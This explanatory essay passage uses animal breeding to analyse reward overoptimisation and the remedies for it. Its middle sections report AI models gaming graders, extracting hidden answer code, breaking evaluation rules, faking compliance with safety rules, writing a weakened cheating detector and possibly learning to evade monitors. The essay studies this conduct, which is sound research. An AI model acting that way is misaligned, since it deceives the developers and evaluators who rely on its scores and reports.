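Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly the gain disappears. Researchers have to estimate both from data, separately for each method. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the best of 10 answers scores 0.83 points above the original model's average, and the best of about 150 scores 1.00 above it. Choosing from more answers than that lowers the score, to 0.95 above the average for the best of 1,000 and 0.66 for the best of 60,000.

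Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve has a known flaw near the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

Larger proxies withstood optimisation better. In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size, while in reinforcement learning β fell as the proxy grew and α stayed about the same. Training on more comparisons also helped, but a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about as large.

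Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score, so KL divergence is a bad way to compare the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

### Which kind of Goodhart the curves show

Gao and colleagues relate their curves to the four mechanisms. For regressional Goodhart, they assume that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Each extra point of proxy score then raises the expected gold score by a fixed fraction of a point, which corresponds to heritability in the breeder's equation. This makes α smaller for the gold score than the proxy's own rise would suggest. Such noise can't make the gold score fall, so the observed fall needs another explanation,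 such as the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier or a different mechanism.

The researchers think extremal Goodhart caused most of the fall, and so most of β, because optimisation reached answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. That would explain why larger proxies, which probably cope better with unfamiliar answers, had a smaller β. The experiment did not test this directly. These curves also cannot be used to distinguish causal from regressional Goodhart, which would look much the same.

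They did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, in which a model deliberately manipulates its reward, because the models of 2022 were not capable enough to do so. They warned that the curves might break down once models became capable of this.

The gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people. It had the same architecture as the proxies and may have shared some of their mistakes, which the experiment would not detect. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

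### What later work changed

The 2022 experiment found no clear formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution, using a limited set of comparisons. The most that anyone can gain is

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

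where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question.

K in this formula explains why the gold score first rises with the square root of the KL divergence. The best of n draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as n grows, just as a breeder's selection intensity rises slowly as the cut-off gets stricter. M sets a ceiling that more optimisation cannot raise and more data raises only slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by 37 per cent.

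Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the formula's square root of log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gold score. A curve in plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, and fitted slightly better than the square root when the comparisons contained random errors. With larger proxies and error-free comparisons, statistical tests favoured the square root. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but less decisive about the exact formula.

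The theory of Aouad and colleagues explains the rise and the ceiling better than the fall. Their proof that the ceiling is nearly reachable covers a case where the proxy is the best possible estimate given the comparisons, and a higher expected score on such a proxy always means higher expected quality. Real reward models are worse estimates, especially on unfamiliar answers. Aouad and colleagues also cite work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Their own experiment again used a gold model in place of people, and it selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model.

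### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Newer models write and run programs, search files and use the internet. An automatic grader often runs on a computer the model can access, so the model may be able to change how the grader works or find the expected answer. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a trained system scores high by means its designers did not want. Many also call it cheating, which here describes the model's behaviour and does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

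*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported increasingly clear examples of reward hacking in several developers' models. Some models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores. The models also showed that they knew users would not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its reward, then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to follow safety rules. When the researchers asked it to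 help with the study's code, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting such behaviour.

Nobody had trained the model to deceive, so its deception resembles what breeders call a correlated response, a change in a trait that was not itself selected for. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation but not in programming tasks, so a developer who tested only conversation would have thought the problem solved. Telling the model during training that exploits were allowed greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strict warnings increased it. Because the model had received hints, the study shows what can follow from reward hacking, but not how often ordinary training leads to it.

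By June 2026, cheating was frequent enough to spoil an important measurement. METR estimates a model's *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to do this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

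| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The last is also far longer than any of the tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR had to rely on other benchmarks and the general trend instead, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

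The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in tests of hacking skill, which have rules about what a model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to break those rules in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI regards its figures as lower bounds because the program that searched the records may have missed some attempts.

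AI models cheat far more often in tests that give them a tempting opportunity. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents hard assignments that clearly called for honest work but contained clues to a hidden answer or another shortcut. The agents' average scores across ten kinds of task ranged from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok 4.7. One of the ten measured flattery of the user's views instead of rule-breaking.

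How often an agent cheats on one kind of task is a poor guide to how often it will cheat on another. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2 per cent of board games but in all the business assignments. A low average is also weak evidence of honesty, because it shows only that the agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that were planted in the tests.

Still, some of the same models were at the extremes in a separate test by the security company Gray Swan. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports reward hacking rates of 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest, 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test had only 25 scenarios, so small differences between models mean little.

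Such large gaps between capable models suggest that greater ability does not make cheating inevitable. AISI found no clear link between capability and attempts to cheat, and attributes much of the variation to training methods. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models and found exploit rates from 0 to 13.9 per cent, with higher rates after reinforcement learning. But models that almost never used exploits on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions, so a model may look honest mainly because it can still solve the tasks without cheating.

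Reward hacking has also occurred outside tests designed to find it. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic abandoned part of a training run after agents learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. They also say that reward hacking contributed to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents breached the company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

### More like the milk dealer than the cow

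Cows do not know that their milk is being recorded. If selection for yield makes them less fertile, the breeder can find the problem by measuring fertility. Similarly, in the 2022 experiment with best-of-n sampling, the language model wrote its answers without any information about the proxy, and the selection step picked those that happened to exploit the proxy's mistakes.

The dealer who put melamine in milk knew that the laboratory measured nitrogen. Some recent models can likewise work out how a grader operates and use that knowledge. In one CheatBench task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its ability. A log file showed where a colleague had stored some accepted designs. After seven failed attempts, the model wrote that it should not look at or copy them, but its next command opened the file that held them. AISI also saw models consider whether an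 action would be cheating and then take it.

This makes a grader's past accuracy a poor guide to its future accuracy, as it was for the nitrogen test. Programming tests may separate good programs from bad ones almost perfectly when every program is an honest attempt, but they can fail completely once a model finds the expected outputs and copies them. Subtracting a fixed amount from the scores would not help the developer, just as it would not help the dairy.

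Models that can change the scoring code have more power than the dealer, who could tamper with the milk but not the laboratory's equipment. They are more like the farm staff who recorded weak piglets as stillborn, because those staff also controlled the record of their own work.

The comparison has limits. A dealer who expected a more detailed test would probably leave out the melamine that day, but Phan and colleagues found no less cheating in runs where agents suspected a test of their honesty than in other runs. AISI found that models often gave no reasoning about the cheating action and, when asked afterwards, called it wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, and some cheating may be closer to a habit from training than to a plan.

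The dealer also wanted money before the dairy introduced a protein test, whereas a model's tendency to cheat can come from the reward itself. If an exploit earns a high score, training makes similar behaviour more likely, much as selecting hens on their own egg counts can favour birds that injure their cage-mates. The developer shapes the model's behaviour, as a breeder does, and also sets the test that the model can cheat, as the dairy did.

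That double role creates a problem with punishing cheats. A dairy that drops every dealer it catches is left with honest dealers and those who cheat too skilfully to be caught. Training that penalises only the cheating a monitor detects could likewise favour cheating the monitor misses. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* that evading monitors can become a model's most efficient way to earn its reward, and that this was mainly a theoretical concern until recently.

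METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse behaviour. METR says it might worry more if a later model appeared to cheat much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. Determining whether a model was cheating less or hiding it better would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers do not normally have before a release.

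## Which of the breeders' remedies work for learning systems

Dairy breeders slowed the decline in cows' fertility by adding fertility to their selection index, and poultry breeders reduced pecking by testing hens in family groups. AI developers have counterparts to these and several other remedies from food production. Some work well in training, but others fail despite having worked on farms.

### Adding rewards together

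A developer can combine several rewards, much as a breeder's index combines milk and fertility. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes splitting a goal into explicit parts as a main way to stop a model from exploiting a single crude score.

Adding rewards together with equal weights can still go badly wrong. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes language models trained on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, the model learned to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers, and the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while the accuracy part fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

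Yuan and colleagues then let the weights change during training. Their program puts more weight on any reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or stops improving. These are the average scores out of 100 on three sets of test problems for Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Further training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
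| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Changing weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

A developer who judged the models by the average would choose the one that had become much worse at mathematics. Fixed weights don't always make a model worse. They raised the accuracy of another model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, from 8.5 to 15.9, although changing weights raised it to 18.6.

Reducing the weight on the easy reward may not help, because a common training method can cancel the reduction. The method generates several answers to each problem, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and four of them are short. If brevity has a weight of 0.5, the short answers get 0.5 and the long ones get 0, which become +1 and −1 after the adjustment. A weight of 0.1 also gives +1 and −1, so the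 model learns just as strongly to be brief.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B solved 63 per cent of test problems in at least one of four attempts after training for correctness alone. When it was trained with a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, it solved only 21 per cent, giving bare guesses that averaged nine tokens (words or pieces of words).

Li and colleagues avoided most of this loss by rewarding brevity only in correct answers. A wrong answer earned 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. The model then solved 58 per cent of the problems, with answers 44 per cent shorter than after training for correctness alone. When long correct answers also earned 0, the model solved only 22 per cent.

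A breeder could do something similar by rejecting cows that fail to conceive and ranking the rest on milk. In both cases, someone has to decide which property comes first. Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward separately and prioritise the one that changes it least, because learning a shortcut usually changes a model a lot. This gave correctness priority in all their tests, but they acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee a good reward. Their method also does not protect against a model learning to fake correctness.

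*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) instead subtracts penalties for hacking from the reward. These penalties miss any exploit that nobody has thought of, just as a test for melamine misses other adulterants.

### Setting limits

A breeder's restricted index holds fertility constant while other traits improve. The counterpart for language models is constrained reinforcement learning, which maximises some rewards while keeping others above a minimum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) writes the objective as

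average of (Σ wₖRₖ + Σ λⱼRⱼ) − β × KL(trained model, original model)

The developer fixes the weights w on the rewards that the model is trained to maximise. Each λ is an adjustable weight on a reward that must stay above a minimum. The final term penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Training alternates between improving the model and adjusting each λ, which rises when its reward falls below the minimum, as in the lettuce controller. *IR³* (2026) proposes using this kind of constraint to limit reward hacking itself and compares λ to a thermostat.

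According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the mathematical guarantee for this method holds only on average over the versions of the model that training produces, and a developer cannot average the parameters of a large model. The paper's alternative is a fixed penalty that applies only when the average harm score exceeds the limit. This removes the need to average over versions, but the limit still applies to the average answer. A model can meet it with many harmless answers and a few very harmful ones, just as a herd can keep its average fertility while some cows become infertile.

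In Li and colleagues' brevity experiment, a constrained method solved 22 per cent of problems, no better than the plain sum. Limiting a secondary property is therefore not enough to protect the main goal.

### Selecting less hard

A breeder who is unsure of a proxy can keep more of the animals. A developer can similarly penalise a model for departing from its original behaviour. The usual formula is

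adjusted reward = reward − β × log(new probability / original probability)

If training makes an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, so the penalty is 0.46 points at β = 0.2 and 0.023 points at β = 0.01.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed a penalty weight (β) of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation with a single reward model, and a penalty that strong significantly reduced the quality of the answers. Li and colleagues also cite work showing that such a penalty fails on its own when errors in the reward have heavy tails, because a large enough error can outweigh it.

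*Quantilisation* limits selection in a different way. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it. A quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. The flour buyer did this by accepting the top fortieth of readings. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, or ten times when q = 0.1.

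Breeders who keep the top 5 per cent of a herd and mate them at random are also quantilising. If one animal in 1,000 carries a harmful gene, at most one in 50 of the chosen parents will carry it. But if their offspring carry it at the same rate, a second round of selection could raise the share to two in five, and a third to 100 per cent. The same problem arises when a developer repeatedly trains a model on its own best answers. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers also do badly in repeated games.

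*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. A program that maximised the proxy made the robot lean until it fell over. The quantilisers, which learned from the human demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy, outperformed the maximiser in all three tasks.

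Imitation, which copies all the demonstrations, is a harder standard to beat. A quantiliser clearly beat it only in the hopping task, where it copied the top 1 per cent, and quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Taylor's guarantee also requires a limit on how far the proxy can underrate an action. Only the pinball task met that condition, and quantilisation did not beat imitation there.

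Choosing the trusted distribution is also difficult, and Demski and Garrabrant leave open how to do it. A language model before reinforcement learning is a natural candidate, but it may already do some harmful things. Quantilisation could make these up to 1/q times as common if they score well on the proxy.

### Stopping before the goal falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why a reward can help at first and then do harm. They represent each way of behaving as a point whose coordinates show how often the program takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The possible points form a solid with flat sides. A reward corresponds to an arrow, and the program earns more by moving in the arrow's direction.

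If the arrows for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, following the proxy from inside the solid raises both. Once the program reaches a side, it can only slide along that side, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

Suppose a program can choose any non-negative values of x and y, as long as 2x + y is at most 2. The developer wants a high x but rewards x + y, so the directions in which the true reward and the proxy increase fastest are 45 degrees apart. Starting from zero, the program increases x and y equally until both are 0.67. It then keeps 2x + y at 2 while lowering x and raising y, until x = 0 and y = 2. The proxy rises from 0 to 1.33 and then to 2, while the true reward rises from 0 to 0.67 and then falls back to 0.

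Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping when

gain in proxy ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow

where θ is the largest angle the developer thinks possible between the two arrows. In the example, the arrow's length is 1.41 and θ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance at first but only 0.45 along the edge. The rule therefore stops the program at the edge, where the true reward is highest on its path.

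The rule is cautious because it has to allow for every true reward within the angle θ. A developer who wanted y instead of x would have the same proxy and the same angle. For that developer, moving along the edge raises the true reward from 0.67 to 2, so following the rule would lose two thirds of that reward.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small simulated worlds, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of them. That share depends on the worlds and proxies they chose, so it does not predict how often real training will fail. Their rule prevented the fall every time, but lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the world. They recommend the rule where avoiding a fall is essential, since ordinary optimisation can give a better result.

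If the developer underestimates the angle, the rule may stop too late to prevent any of the damage. Exact calculation is also impractical, even in fairly small worlds, so the experiments used an approximation. For a large language model, a simpler version is to stop when scores on a separate test of quality begin to fall.

### Several reward models

A dairy that measures sugar and minerals as well as nitrogen makes milk harder to fake. Developers can likewise use an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that score the same answer. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same comparisons, with different random starting values and the data in a different order. They combined the scores in three ways:

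- *Mean*: the average score.
- *Worst case*: the lowest score.
- *Uncertainty-weighted*: the average minus a multiple of the variance between the models.

Suppose five models give one answer scores of 9, 3, 3, 3 and 2, and another answer 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. The first answer has the higher mean, 4.0 to 3.8, because one model gave it a 9, which may be far too high. The worst-case method ranks the second answer higher, by 3 to 2. The uncertainty-weighted method does too, by 3.7 to 0.8, if it subtracts 0.5 times the variance from the mean.

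As in the 2022 experiment on overoptimisation, a larger reward model stood in for people. Coste and colleagues mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons in some runs, because human judges often disagree. Picking the best of up to 12,500 answers by the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted score caused no visible overoptimisation, even with mislabelled comparisons. Picking by the mean score caused some when comparisons were mislabelled. Final quality was up to about 75 per cent higher than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted methods also needed a penalty for moving away from the original model, but a penalty weight (β) of 0.01 was enough instead of 0.2.

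These results are impressive, but the experiment's design favoured ensembles. The large reward model defined what counted as a good answer, and the false labels were random. If human judges consistently prefer confident answers, all five reward models may learn to overrate confidence.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much shared errors matter. If J judges each have an error variance of σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then

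variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the judges' errors are independent, ρ is zero and nine judges reduce the variance to a ninth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges. At that correlation the formula gives a variance of 0.46σ², the same as 2.18 independent judges would give. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 2.56 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1 per cent of Kohli's test items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together.

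Errors that all the judges share are also invisible in the scores. If every judge adds a point for a confident tone, the scores look the same as if confident answers were a point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that developers cannot tell these cases apart without outside evidence or further assumptions. Penalising disagreement therefore does not help with these errors, just as repeating a nitrogen test on adulterated milk does not correct the result.

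In a test with school mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab used five judges to pick the best of 32 answers from a small language model. Averaging the judges' scores selected a correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems, although about 37 per cent had at least one correct answer among the 32. This was 2.8 percentage points better than using one judge, and the selected answers' scores were less inflated. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better at finding correct answers. The small model rarely solved a problem, so the test does not show how well ensembles work with stronger models.

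*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) similarly concludes that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it without information about unfamiliar answers. Ensembles are most useful against errors that differ between reward models, so developers need a different kind of check for errors the models share.

### Checks kept out of training

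A milk-powder factory corrects its moisture sensor with laboratory tests that the controller does not use. A developer can likewise keep a *held-out* test, which plays no part in training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes comparing scores from the reward model used in training with scores from a held-out one. A growing gap shows that the trained model is exploiting the first reward model's mistakes.

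A held-out reward model is still a proxy. Afrin and Shihab compared two such models from different model families. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions. On open-ended questions, a developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which model they used.

Fresh human judgements are better evidence of what people prefer, but they are expensive. If people compare the new model's answers with the old model's 2,500 times and are evenly split, the standard error is one percentage point, so a fall of two points would be barely detectable. To find a problem that affects only one kind of task, the developer would need many comparisons on tasks of that kind. People can also be fooled by an answer that only looks right, so experts should check some answers in detail.

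A held-out test loses value when developers use it to choose between models. If 20 versions are equally good and each result has a standard error of one point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. As with the best-scoring cookie recipe, the developer should test the chosen version again, with new questions and new judges.

Human checks can also make early stopping less wasteful. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using expert judgement to estimate the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A smaller estimate, if well supported, would allow training to continue for longer.

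### Rewarding the group

Muir reduced deaths among hens by selecting whole families on their performance in shared cages. Developers training several agents to work together can similarly give each agent the team's score, so that no agent gains by taking credit for another's work.

A shared score makes it harder for each agent to learn what it did well. If nine agents' contributions to the total are independent and equally variable, the correlation between one agent's contribution and the team's score is 1/√9, or about 0.33. An agent that contributes little may still earn a high reward because the other eight did well.

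One solution is to run the task again without the agent, or with a standard replacement, and reward the agent for the difference:

agent's reward = team's score − score without the agent

If an agent completes ten subtasks but stops its teammates from completing 16, its reward is −6. A poultry breeder cannot directly measure a hen's net effect on her cage, because nobody can rerun the same year in the same cage without her. A team of software agents can be rerun with one agent missing, though this takes extra computing.

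Neither reward corrects a bad measure of the team's work. Agents that share a score all benefit when one of them fools the grader, so they may learn to help that agent do it. Results from models trained alone, such as those of Li and colleagues, cannot show how often this would happen.

### How well the comparison with breeding holds

Breeders can estimate genetic correlations before selecting any animals, and the angle in Karwowski and colleagues' work plays a similar role. An angle below 90 degrees corresponds to a positive correlation, so the true reward initially rises with the proxy. In both cases, the initial estimate can become misleading as selection or training continues.

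Developers have some advantages over breeders. The University of Minnesota had to feed and house its unselected cows for decades to learn what selection had changed, while a developer can store an exact copy of the original model. Developers can also undo mistakes more easily. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, a developer with a copy from step 35 could have returned to it at step 40 and changed the weights. A breeder who finds that fertility has fallen needs several generations to restore it.

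However, training can cause damage much faster than breeding, so developers need to check for it more often. Training can also make a very rare behaviour the usual one. Li and colleagues found that the original models almost never gave the hard-coded answers that later became dominant. A breeder chooses among animals that have survived and grown, which limits how strange the next generation can be.

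Cows also do not change their behaviour when someone records their milk. Demski and Garrabrant warn that an adversary may wait until testing is over before manipulating a measure. If a model can recognise a test, good results in many tests are weaker evidence than good results over many generations of cows. The risk will vary between models. In CheatBench, agents that suspected their honesty was being tested cheated no less than others.

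A sceptic could say that the comparison with breeding adds nothing to the formal results. The breeder's equation is a regression, an index is a weighted sum, and the theorems about incomplete rewards and heavy-tailed errors do not involve cattle. The comparison can also mislead. Adding fertility to the index worked in dairy herds, so a developer might expect adding a correctness reward to work equally well, but with such a reward Li and colleagues' models learned to guess.

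Farm records show what happened when people optimised real proxies for decades and could later measure what they had lost, whereas Coste and colleagues used a reward model in place of people, and Karwowski and colleagues used small artificial worlds. The farm records also cover what the theorems leave out, such as how genetic correlations changed and how long organisations took to respond.

A remedy that works in cattle still has to be tested in a learning system, so farm records can't settle which training method to use. They are more useful for deciding what to monitor, because they give developers good reason to measure properties that the reward leaves out and to keep measuring them after the first results look good.
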